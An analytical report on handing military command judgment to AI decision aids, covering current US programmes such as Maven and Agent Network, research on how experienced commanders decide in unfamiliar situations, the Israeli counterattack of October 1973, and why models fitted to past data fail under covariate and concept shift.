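# Delegating Military Command Judgment to AI in Novel Battlefield Conditions

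## What is being handed to machines, and what makes a situation new?

Military command is deciding what armed forces will do and directing them while they do it. Armed forces, most visibly those of the United States, now use AI systems for some of this work, such as sorting sensor reports, drafting plans and presenting options to commanders. Much of this software is a decision aid, which informs or recommends while a person decides. Some of it moves towards delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine authority to decide within stated limits, while the person who delegates remains responsible. Commanders and AI models both learn from the past, through experience and data respectively, but an enemy has good reason to make the next battle different.

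The US Army planned its field network for conditions that have since changed. In 2004 it began fielding the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, the communications system its headquarters would rely on for two decades. Transmitting then became more dangerous with the war in Ukraine, where even very small signals can bring drones down on a unit within minutes, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The Army is now collecting the old equipment, and Lt. Col. Christopher Vanderberg, who commands a signal battalion, wants gear that his soldiers can set up and tear down before the enemy finds them. An officer or a model trained on the earlier period might see heavy radio traffic as a sign that a headquarters is working well, and miss that it has become a target.

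### The parts of command work

Command judgment means deciding, with authority over forces, what a situation is, what matters in it and what risk to accept. Command also involves a lot of other work. In a brigade ordered to seize a bridge, for example, the staff gathers information such as drone video, prisoners' statements and fuel levels. Someone has to judge the situation, which here means working out whether the enemy is defending the bridge or covering a withdrawal. The staff then generates courses of action, or candidate plans, such as rushing the bridge, fording the river upstream or waiting for artillery. The commander chooses one and accepts its risk. If the enemy then blows up the bridge at dawn, the brigade has to adjust during execution, guided by what it knows of why the higher commander wanted the bridge.

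Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes systems by which stages they affect in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American strategist John Boyd devised this cycle to explain air combat in the Korean War. On Drinkall's account, some systems help only with observing and orienting, by pulling battlefield data together and displaying it. Others suggest courses of action and so reshape the decision.

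Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that once machines sort and correlate information, people interpret a picture the machine assembled instead of assembling it themselves. The machine then affects the choice by shaping what people notice, even if it never suggests a plan. Dividing command work into parts is therefore a good way to find out who holds authority at each point, but it reveals little about who has influence.

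Drinkall also separates three degrees of delegation: a chatbot that advises, a system that suggests courses of action but cannot execute them, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) with authority to act. He applies these degrees to whole systems, but they are more informative when applied to each part of the work separately.

| Part of command work | Machine advises | Machine proposes, a person approves | Machine acts within limits |
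|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Answers questions about the reports on hand | Drafts a plan for where drones should look | Redirects the drones |
| Judging the situation | Points out an odd formation | Submits an assessment of enemy intent | Changes the shared picture on which other units act |
| Generating courses of action | Comments on the staff's plans | Drafts several plans and tests them in simulation | Discards plans before anyone sees them |
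| Choosing | Compares the risks | Recommends a plan and prepares the order | Issues the order |
| Adjusting during execution | Warns that events have left the plan behind | Proposes a change and waits | Changes routes, targets or timing |

One system can sit in different columns on different rows. Pfaff gives an invented example in which sensors pick up armoured vehicles in a contested valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The model flags the formation and, unprompted, searches earlier reporting for a precedent. It acts independently only in gathering information. The soldiers supply the hypotheses, such as a feint or cover for air defences or long-range weapons nearby, and then set the model to look for signs of each.

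Independent action in the upper rows is also less harmless than it looks. A machine that discards weak plans has not formally chosen anything, but the commander cannot pick a plan the machine has already removed.

Canter (2026), who did headquarters paperwork at the Pentagon and the White House, makes a similar case about it in *Automating the Action Officer*. He splits staff work into requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation, and argues that the useful question is where to automate. He warns that too much automation erodes critical thinking and the chain of accountability, while uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. He also observes that bureaucratic and automated processes both perform best on predictable work. Many of the assignments that reach a senior staff are ambiguous, so automation is least suited to the work that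 most needs judgment.

### What armed forces hand over in late 2026

The public record is mostly American, and US contracts and official statements are much easier to find than those from other countries. Drinkall also mentions British trials of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) for training and intelligence, and China's decision to make AI in military planning a national priority.

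US policy puts speed first. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, said it would become an "AI-first" force. It wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and it told its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", and it gave a monthly board the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The 30-day target probably creates a problem for commanders that the department does not discuss, because a staff may never work with one model long enough to learn where it goes wrong.

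Palantir's Maven Smart System is used mainly to gather information and judge the situation. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the platform fuses object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records and supply data. Since 1 October, an order has allowed authorised Marines at any echelon of the commands it covers to have an account. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users across the department rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, in the conflict with Iran. That average of about 340 targets a day is good evidence of pace, but it does not show who judged each target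 or for how long.

Maven's role in the decision is less clear. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley heads, describes it as a tool for fusing sensor data and detecting objects in real time. Drinkall includes it among the systems that suggest courses of action, but he infers that it uses language models and does not document this.

Two other programmes are clearly meant to generate options. One, Thunderforge, began as a prototype contract in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would provide planning and decision support first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. Drinkall adds that its designers meant it to draft operations plans and orders and to wargame them automatically. These accounts describe intentions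 at the start of the contract and do not show what planners use today.

The newer programme is Agent Network. In an undated release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Department of War officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders within seconds. They say the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. By this account, machines may gather information, judge it and propose options, but a person chooses. The January memorandum described the same project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. That wording leaves room for machines to play a larger role than the release describes.

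GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, has far more users but is much less involved in command. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel have used it for back-office and other tasks, about half a million of them almost daily. Staff had built some 100,000 agents on it by the spring. Officials also plan to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks, which would bring the models closer to operational planning.

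The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is the least finished of these systems. III Armored Corps is receiving two of its four layers, computing infrastructure and the network that carries the data. The data and application layers, which would contain most of the AI, come later. An Army official told DefenseScoop that I Corps would receive all four layers, beginning with software in October. Anduril's contract for that expansion is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). A division tried the full system in the Mojave Desert in July against a dedicated opposing force. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

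### Four kinds of novelty

A novel situation is one whose important features lie outside the experience of the commander, the training data of the machine, or both. Novelty differs from ordinary uncertainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its report on military decision aids that nobody can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do. That is true even in the most familiar kind of fight. Novelty adds a further problem because it makes the experience or data used to estimate the odds less reliable.

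Sometimes a situation is new because a familiar thing turns up in an unfamiliar setting. Some of the Next Generation hardware struggled in the Mojave heat, and the first corps to receive the full system is focused on the Pacific, which differs from the Mojave in more than heat. Software can have the same problem. Edwards (2025) reported that the Army was testing target recognition software that its developers had trained to identify tanks. Such software may encounter tanks that look unfamiliar because they are half under snow or parked inside a barn.

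With a new weapon or tactic, however, there may be no earlier example to recognise. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, reports Gen. Dan Caine's warning that US formations must now expect autonomous systems to hunt them while an enemy jams their signals and tracks their movements in real time. Few serving officers have commanded under all of these conditions at once.

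The relation between cause and effect can also change while everything looks the same, as happened with radio traffic in Ukraine. The set, the operator and the message may be no different from those of 2004, but the transmission now leads to a drone strike. This kind of novelty is hard to notice because only the consequences look unusual, and they come late.

Lastly, an enemy may use deception, which differs from the other kinds in that somebody is choosing what the observer sees. The armour in Pfaff's valley may be a feint, arranged for the sensors that found it. CSET lists deception among the things that skew the data decision aids depend on. In Pfaff's example the formation looked odd, and the model flagged it. A more skilful enemy would arrange the vehicles to look like a routine defence, so that neither the soldiers nor the model would have a reason to investigate.

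### New to whom?

People and machines learn from different material, so the same situation can be new to one and old to the other.

| | Familiar to the machine | New to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the commander** | Tanks cross open ground of a kind that both have met many times | An officer back from Ukraine knows what a radio signal now brings; the model's data predate the change |
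| **New to the commander** | An officer meets a radar type for the first time; the model's data hold thousands of its emissions | Autonomous hunters attack under heavy jamming, in a form that neither has met |

When a situation is new to only the officer or only the model, the other can in principle supply the missing experience, provided someone notices which of them lacks it. The officer back from Ukraine should overrule the model about the radios, and the officer facing the strange radar should probably listen to it. When the situation is new to both, neither has relevant experience. Engineers call inputs out of distribution when they differ systematically from the data used to train and test the model.

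This last case may not be rare, because a situation that is new to the commander is probably more likely to be new to the machine too. Suppose that one situation in five is new to the commander and one in five is new to the machine. If the two were independent, only one in twenty-five would be new to both. But the Department of War counts among its advantages "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations, and its senior officers made their careers in those same decades. Where the officers' experience and the machine's data share the same gaps, the proportion could rise towards one in five. CSET adds that data about combat are scarce, which makes more situations new to the machine, whatever the commander knows.

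### Sound judgment as the standard

This report compares ways of dividing command between people and machines by the soundness of the resulting judgment, because whether the battle was won is a bad standard. A decision counts as sound here if it is reasonable given what could be known at the time, lawful, consistent with the higher commander's purpose, and open to revision when the evidence changes.

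In the bridge example, one commander might study the reports, conclude that the enemy has mined the bridge, ford upstream and lose vehicles to a flood that no one could have forecast. Another might ignore the reports, drive straight across and get away with it because the charges fail to go off. The second commander gets the better result despite using worse judgment. Pfaff argues more generally that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations.

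A single result can be misleading. If the better of two plans works seven times in ten and the worse one four times in ten, a critic who judges by one battle will condemn the right choice three times in ten. The results of a hundred similar battles would show which plan is better, but a new situation, almost by definition, has few similar cases to compare.

The same gap affects trust in machines. Pfaff notes that when a model identifies a tank, an operator can check the sensor data, so the model can build a meaningful track record. But when a model proposes a plan or infers the enemy's intentions, the operator often has nothing to check the output against beforehand, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether it was right.

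A fair objection is that a standard of soundness could become an excuse for officers who lose, because soundness is easier to dispute than results. The definition gives some protection. What a commander could have known includes what the commander would have learned by asking, and a decision fails the standard if nobody revisits it as reports change, however sensible it was when made. With an AI aid in the headquarters, the standard arguably demands more, because the commander could have known about any warning in the system that a reasonable question would have brought out.

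The Department of War has told its AI office to track deployment speed, operational cycle time, system usage and mission impact. A headquarters could score well on all four while its judgment got worse. Stanley raised a related concern after citing the 13,000 targets. He said the department had underestimated the length of past wars, and asked whether its supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years.

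## How do experienced commanders decide when a situation is unfamiliar?

Staff colleges have long taught officers to decide by gathering facts, drawing up several courses of action, comparing them and choosing the best. Experienced officers in the field often decide differently. In the mid-1980s the US Army Research Institute began funding psychologists to study how, partly because earlier decision aids built on the comparison method had disappointed their sponsors. Those aids became less helpful as problems grew more complex, which is when commanders most want help. The new field, called naturalistic decision making, studies how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty. Its evidence is fairly strong for familiar situations but much thinner for unfamiliar ones.

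### Three forms of recognition

Gary Klein, one of the psychologists the Army funded, developed the field's best-known account with his colleagues. In a recognition-primed decision, a person recognises a situation as typical, chooses the first workable action it suggests, and checks that action by imagining it carried out. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three forms, which differ in how much work the person has to do.

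In the simplest case, the commander recognizes the situation immediately. Suppose a brigade commander nearing a bridge sees a thin screen of infantry with engineers' trucks behind it, and has met rearguards like this before. From that experience, the commander recognizes a reasonable goal (take the bridge intact), the cues to watch (the engineers), what to expect (the enemy will blow the bridge once the last trucks are over) and a typical action (rush the bridge now). Klein thinks this is probably the most common case. He still counts it as a decision, because a less experienced officer might have done something different.

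The expectation can also alert the commander to a misreading of the situation. If the trucks stay on the near bank and the engineers start laying mines there, the enemy may not be withdrawing. The commander then moves to the second form, diagnosis, and builds a story that accounts for the reports. If two readings are plausible, the commander may build a story for each and judge which is more coherent, still without comparing plans.

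The third form applies when the commander understands the situation but is unsure what to do. The commander imagines an action step by step and fixes any flaws. If a flaw can't be fixed, the commander considers the next most typical action instead. *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup D'oeil* (Athens, 1992), a US Marine officer's test of Klein's account against two generals' memoirs, gives an example from Burma in 1944. Two hours before a glider assault, a photograph showed tree trunks blocking one of the landing sites, and a subordinate urged William Slim, the British army commander, to call it off. Slim imagined that if he cancelled, Japanese aircraft would catch the gliders massed on the ground, and a brigade already forward would have nobody to link up with. He let the operation go ahead.

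All three forms draw on the same store of experience. When commanders imagine an action to test it, they rely on the same beliefs about cause and effect that suggested the action, so the test is not independent. For example, an officer who still thinks heavy radio traffic is harmless will imagine carrying out a plan that involves a lot of it and find nothing wrong.

### The evidence for recognition

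Klein and two colleagues based their account on interviews with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at fires. The interviews covered more than 30 difficult incidents and 156 decision points. Conditions changed about five times in each incident, and the commanders made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. The commanders reported that they did not compare options at all, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

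Klein and his colleagues later studied tank platoon leaders, wildland firefighters, design engineers and brigade-level planners. In Klein's review of this work, experienced people made between 50% and 95% of their decisions by recognition. In real incidents, officers on US Navy cruisers with the AEGIS air-defence system compared options less than 5% of the time.

The range is wide, and at its low end recognition leaves half the decisions unexplained. These figures also measure only how often people rely on recognition, not how well it works. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* how that disaster led the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress.

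A chess experiment comes closer to measuring quality. Klein and his colleagues asked 16 skilled players to think aloud about four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had already judged 20 of the 124 legal moves playable. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were playable, compared with about 16% expected from picking at random.

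So skilled people's first ideas are much better than chance. But 23 of the 64 first moves earned no points, even though the players were good and the rules of chess never change. Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge. The cleanest evidence for recognition therefore comes from a setting very unlike a changed battlefield.

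### Self-report and successful experts

Much of this research relies on people explaining their own decisions afterwards, and people are not very good at that. Klein grants that poor memory can distort the accounts, and treats the interviews as a source of hypotheses. Kahneman and Klein agree that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, but argue that careful questions about specific incidents can still uncover something real. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect babies developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Interviewers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues.

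That is good evidence that interviews can find cues people use, but weaker evidence that commanders compared no options, since people may not remember an option they rejected in half a second. Studies that recorded people at work help with this problem, including the chess experiment and videotapes of airline crews handling emergencies in a simulator.

How researchers select experts is a harder problem. They usually pick people with a good reputation among colleagues and a history of success. Interviews with these people can show how good commanders think, but not how often the same thinking leads others to disaster. Researchers also tend to treat what the best practitioners do as the standard of good performance, because the tasks have no agreed right answer. This is reasonable for house fires, since some captains have put out hundreds. But nobody has a record of success in a novel situation,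 so there may be no expert to set the standard.

### What officers do without a match

Pounds and Fallesen (1998), in *Problem Solving of Mid-Career Army Officers*, studied unfamiliar problems more directly. They interviewed 82 US Army officers, mostly from the combat arms, at four posts. Each officer described a hard problem from their own career, then worked through two role-played ones aloud. In one, an armoured battalion commander learns that the enemy is in the assembly area ahead and at a bridge that friendly troops were supposed to hold. In the other, an infantry company commander is suddenly ordered to rescue an American ambassador from captors. Many officers protested that they had no training for a hostage rescue and that it was a job for Special Forces or Rangers, but they produced a plan when pressed.

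The officers rated how familiar each problem was and how much they had used each of four approaches, which the researchers described without labels.

| Approach | What the officer does | Reported use as familiarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Sees a known type of problem and imagines the usual solution to find its pitfalls | Rises |
| Dominance | Picks a promising option, looks for any disadvantage against the others, and reconsiders or discards it if there is one | Falls |
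| Procedural | Analyses several options separately, then compares them | No clear change |
| Analytic | Weights the criteria, scores every option and takes the highest total | No clear change |

Pounds and Fallesen pooled 63 familiarity ratings from the two problems, divided them into thirds, and compared the lowest group with the highest. The trends in recognition (p < 0.0001) and dominance (p of about 0.003) are both unlikely to be due to chance. When officers lacked a match, they compared options attribute by attribute, but roughly. They showed no sign of using the formal methods that the Army taught for this purpose.

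A large gap in the study is that nobody measured whether the decisions were any better. The ratings are self-reported, and pooling the two problems makes it hard to separate unfamiliarity from whatever else was different about a hostage rescue. Comparing options may have saved some officers from a bad first idea, or it may equally have made them feel thorough when all the options rested on the same mistake.

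The plans give some reason to worry about the second possibility. Some officers likened the rescue to a raid or to fighting in a town, and one built his raid around the drill for breaching an obstacle. Borrowing like this is sensible, and it is hard to see what else they could have done. But some officers ignored the enemy reaction force in the scenario or made unwarranted assumptions about it. A plan borrowed from a familiar kind of mission accounts for the dangers of that mission, and may miss the one that matters in the new situation. Pounds and Fallesen wondered whether officers who likened the rescue to a raid treated the reaction force differently from those who likened it to fighting in a town, but left the question for later research.

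Officers who followed the same method still disagreed about the goal. On average, they rated the importance of identifying a specific goal at 4.33 out of 5. Yet a review of 58 transcripts found that 17 officers wanted to secure the bridge, 17 wanted to take the assembly area, and 4 could see no goal. A higher commander whose subordinates all meet the same surprise should probably expect them to pursue different goals, even if each one follows the manual.

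Officers who found a problem more familiar recommended plans that gave their troops less protection (p = 0.042), while length of service made no difference. Pounds and Fallesen suggest that familiarity let these officers plan for contingencies that made up for the risk. Overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so the data do not show which explanation is correct.

In one study, officers who knew the type of problem were more likely to think about how the case differed from past ones. Those who did not know it were more likely to write down everything they knew and imagine the worst outcomes. The researchers found these patterns by searching through 48 possible strategies, so the findings are only suggestive. They fit the idea that a person needs to know what a normal case looks like to see what is odd about a new one.

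### Making sense of a situation that does not fit

Klein later worked with other colleagues on the data/frame theory of sensemaking, which describes how people explain events that are still happening. A frame is whatever a person uses to connect the facts, such as a story, map or plan. A few early facts suggest a frame, and the frame then affects which further facts the person looks for and believes. When a fact does not fit, the person can add to the frame, question it, explain the fact away, or replace the frame.

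In an apartment fire that *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) uses as an illustration, the commander does this well. He sees fire in the laundry chute and the basement ceiling, takes it for a fire low in the building, and sends crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They report fire higher up. Then he sees smoke coming from the eaves and realises that the fire has climbed the chute to the fourth floor and spread along the corridor. With this new frame, his goal changes from putting out the fire to getting people out, so he calls for another unit and tells his crews to stop fighting the fire and search. Everyone gets out, though the building is gutted.

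People can also explain away evidence that doesn't fit their frame. One of Pounds and Fallesen's officers recalled an exercise in which the enemy's artillery was too far forward for a defence, which suggested an attack. In what seems to be the same incident, the staff told their general that the layout was odd, but they still did not believe the enemy would attack soon, and they kept to the plan until they knew more. That may have been right. Reports from the field are often wrong, and a commander who changed frames at every odd report would never finish anything. But keeping a frame probably feels much the same at the time whether the frame is good or bad.

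The psychologist Marvin Cohen proposed a way to catch the second case. In his recognition/metacognition model, the commander recognises a situation and then criticises the result, looking for gaps in the story, evidence that conflicts with it, and assumptions it relies on too heavily. The commander corrects these by collecting more information, searching memory or changing an assumption. A quick test comes before this criticism. If time is short, the stakes are low or the situation is routine, the commander acts on the first reading, and otherwise thinks longer. Klein mentions that Cohen trained both AEGIS officers and Army battle commanders. The weak point is the quick test, because the commander has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar, and a competent deception makes it look routine.

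In 1997, Raanan Lipshitz and Orna Strauss studied how people handle doubt they cannot remove, using 102 first-person accounts of decisions made under uncertainty. People who did not understand the situation mostly tried to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by gathering information. People who understood it but lacked facts mostly filled the gaps with assumptions, and people torn between options weighed the pros and cons. Some also prepared for being wrong, for example by holding a reserve, and some pushed the doubt out of mind.

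Pounds and Fallesen's transcripts show much the same behaviour. One officer who could not get information planned a more flexible organisation for his troops. Another said that if he could not reach anybody, he would follow his last order, to occupy the assembly area, and would attack to do so.

Making assumptions, weighing options and holding a reserve are not equally safe in a novel battle. An assumption's reliability depends on the experience behind it, and weighing options requires some idea of where each will lead. Holding a reserve requires much less foresight, because a reserve is useful against dangers that nobody has identified. However, it takes combat power away from the decisive point, and a commander who tries to prepare for every danger may be left too weak to act.

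### When a first impression deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgment, and Klein, who studied skilled performance, expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs enough practice, with good feedback, to have learned them. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but his confidence did not fade.

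An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because a good player learns which bets are favourable, even though any one of them may lose. Experience can therefore still help a commander fight an enemy who bluffs. A novel battle is more like a poker game in which someone has changed the deck without telling the players, so the odds they learned may no longer hold.

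Both conditions must hold for the particular judgment in question. Kahneman and Klein argue that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and have little skill at others. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts. Skill probably varies in a similar way across the tasks of a single headquarters, as the following examples suggest.

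| Judgment | Do the old cues still work in a changed battle? | Does the commander soon learn whether it was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bridge will carry the tanks | Yes, because loads and materials behave as before | Yes, within minutes |
| How long a division needs to cross a river | Mostly, until the enemy finds new ways to interfere | Yes, including in exercises |
| What will follow from a radio transmission | No, once the enemy has new sensors and drones | Sometimes, if the survivors connect the strike with the signal |
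| What the enemy intends | Only partly, because the enemy can stage the cues | Late, and sometimes never |

Even the first row leaves some room for luck. Athens reports that during the retreat from Burma, Slim's 13-ton tanks halted at a bridge with a six-ton limit. Slim asked who had built it, learned that it was a well-known British engineering firm, and reasoned from experience that the firm's permanent bridges would have a safety factor of 100%. The tanks crossed safely, although doubling the limit gives only 12 tons, one ton less than each tank weighed.

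The bottom two rows fail both conditions, and feedback may be the worse problem. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice. Few officers get more than a small fraction of that in battle, and exercises can teach only the dangers their designers thought to include. Kahneman and Klein also give the example of firefighters unprepared for a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the building's structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. The crews had years of experience with other fires but had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

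The first condition also applies to formal methods. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on experience. But formulas are also based on past cases, and their advantage depends on the next case resembling those.

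Klein recommends recognition when time is short, conditions keep changing and the person is experienced, and systematic comparison when time is ample and the person is a novice. A commander in a novel battle has little time but, like a novice, lacks experience of the situation, so this advice doesn't clearly favor either method.

### Adan in the Sinai, October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai. Maj. Gen. Avraham Adan brought a reserve armoured division to the canal front. He had fought in the 1948 war, led a tank battalion, and commanded Israel's armoured corps for five years.

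That experience helped him with some problems. When only part of his division was ready to move, he used a technique he had developed in 1948 and called a creeping deployment, in which units form up while already advancing. On 18 October, after air attacks had battered his bridge over the canal, he noticed two bridge-laying tanks nearby and remembered a demonstration of how to span a small gap with them. Athens treats both as examples of recognition. In both cases he drew on old knowledge of how Israeli equipment and units work, which had not changed much.

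In 1973, Israeli officers' beliefs about the enemy were badly out of date. In the Six Day War of 1967, Israel's air force had destroyed its opponents' aircraft on the ground, and its tanks had reached the Suez Canal within four days. Gawrych (1996), in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army history, argues that this victory led Israeli commanders to expect the Egyptians to fight as poorly the next time. But by 1973 Egypt had air defences that largely kept Israeli aircraft off the battlefield, and infantry with large numbers of antitank weapons. Sending tanks forward quickly in the same desert against the same opponent now had a different result.

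There was early evidence of the change. By the end of the morning of 7 October, the armoured division already at the canal was down from 291 tanks to about 100. That evening Adan, who was short of infantry and artillery, urged his superiors to wait for all the reserves before a major operation. The chief of staff, Lt. Gen. David Elazar, chose a limited attack for the next morning. Adan's division would sweep south while staying at least three kilometres from the canal, out of reach of the densest antitank weapons. Both men had noticed that something was different, and the plan was a reasonable response.

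The plan broke down within hours. Shortly after midnight Maj. Gen. Shmuel Gonen, who headed Southern Command, told Adan to approach the Israeli strongpoints on the canal and prepare to cross. Just before the attack, an Egyptian advance threatened the Israeli flank, and Gonen held back one of Adan's three brigades to meet it. A second brigade was still on the road. That left Adan with two battalions of about 25 tanks each, no air cover and almost no artillery. He chose to go ahead, and the leading brigade moved off at 8:06.

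The brigade then took the wrong road, too far from the canal, and missed the Egyptian positions. At Southern Command, Gonen passed on the good news and played down the bad, and the brigade's easy progress helped convince him that victory was certain. At 10:05 his headquarters reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse. Elazar was in a cabinet meeting, following events through an assistant, and gradually accepted the optimistic reports. At 10:40 Southern Command ordered Adan to cross the canal.

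The data/frame account would describe this as a case where the frame determined what counted as evidence. In 1967, a lack of resistance would have meant that the enemy was beaten, but on 8 October it meant that the tanks were in the wrong place. The mistake also forced the brigade to turn and attack the Egyptian defences head-on, instead of from the flank as planned. One of the two battalions had to pull back for fuel and ammunition, so at 11:00 about 25 tanks attacked a reinforced infantry division. That was about one in seven of the 183 tanks Adan's division had on paper. The Egyptians defeated the counterattack, and Gawrych calls 8 October one of the darkest days in the Israeli army's history.

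Adan later wrote in a memoir that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of our own doctrine" of attacking as fast as possible and carrying the fight into enemy territory. He wrote this knowing how the day had ended, and he was a little hard on his first judgment, because his caution on 7 October was sound. His decision at about eight the next morning to go ahead after losing most of the force the plan assumed is harder to defend. Gonen and Elazar had less excuse, since they kept enlarging the objective as the attacking force shrank. Adan had seen that the battle was new, but neither he nor his superiors treated the loss of those brigades as a reason to stop and reconsider.

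## Why do AI decision aids fail outside the conditions they were built on?

On his second evening of the war, Adan noticed that something had changed since 1967. Most AI models now in service cannot detect such a change. Developers fit a model to past cases, freeze it and release it, and it then processes every new case as if it came from the same set as the old ones. The damage depends on how much the new cases differ from the old, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ.

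### How developers fit a model

To build an aid that labels drone images "tank" or "no tank", developers collect thousands of images with the correct labels. They also choose a mathematical function that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn an image's pixel values into a label. A training program runs the images through the function, compares the output with the correct labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling, and then the developers fix the numbers. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) say in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that they know of no deployed system that keeps learning after release.

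Developers test f on cases they held back from the same collection. Let P stand for the distribution behind that collection, meaning how often each kind of case turns up and with which answer. The test estimates f's average error over P. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 6%, the estimate will usually fall within half a percentage point of the truth. But if battlefield cases come from another distribution, Q, the test puts no limit on the error there, no matter how many images from P it includes.

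Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve fitted through eleven points. Where the points lie close together, the fitted curve stays near the true one. In a wide gap, no data constrain it and it moves away from the true curve, but it still gives a value for every x there.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A distribution of cases has two parts, which multiply:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

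P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is given that input. Either can change between data collection and the battle.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between training and deployment (Q(x) ≠ P(x)), but the probability of each label given an input stays the same (Q(y | x) = P(y | x)). For example, a tank half buried in snow is still a tank, but the training images may include hardly any like it.

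In concept shift, Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x), so the same input now calls for a different answer. The meaning of radio traffic changed in this way during the war in Ukraine, and an enemy who disguises a feint as a routine defence causes concept shift on purpose. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a civilian example that probably involved both kinds of shift. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

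Covariate shift is easier to correct than concept shift, at least in theory. If developers know roughly how common each kind of case will be in war, they can multiply each test error by Q(x)/P(x), the case's frequency in war divided by its frequency in the collected data. The weighted average then estimates the error in war. This fails where P(x) is zero, because the collected data contain no such images to weight. Under concept shift, the inputs may look ordinary, so software that checks for unfamiliar inputs may not detect the problem.

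### How a score can fall from 94% to 77%

Suppose an aid is right in 95% of familiar cases and 50% of novel ones. If q is the share of novel cases, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q = 0.95 − 0.45q

The aid scores 94.1% in testing, where 2% of cases are novel, and 77% in war, where 40% are. Its error rate almost quadruples, from 5.9% to 23%, because it is less accurate on novel cases and war has more of them. The model itself is unchanged, as is its accuracy on both familiar and novel cases.

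Novel cases cause about one in six of an AI decision aid's errors in testing, but 87% in war. An operator who has got used to the aid's mistakes during testing has therefore mostly seen errors on familiar cases, which are a small share of the errors in war.

The testers can't easily fix this by reporting the two figures separately, because a test of 1,000 cases contains only 20 novel ones. An aid that gets half of novel cases right could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on a sample that small.

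Testing can also lead developers to make the wrong improvement. Suppose they can afford to halve the errors on familiar cases or on novel cases, but not both.

| Version of the aid | Right in familiar cases | Right in novel cases | Score in testing | Score in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 95% | 50% | 94.1% | 77% |
| Half the familiar errors removed | 97.5% | 50% | 96.6% | 78.5% |
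| Half the novel errors removed | 95% | 75% | 94.6% | 87% |

A buyer who goes by the test score will choose the second version, which is 8.5 points worse than the third in war.

All of this assumes that a decision aid stays accurate on familiar cases. Under concept shift it may not, because some cases that look familiar now mean something different.

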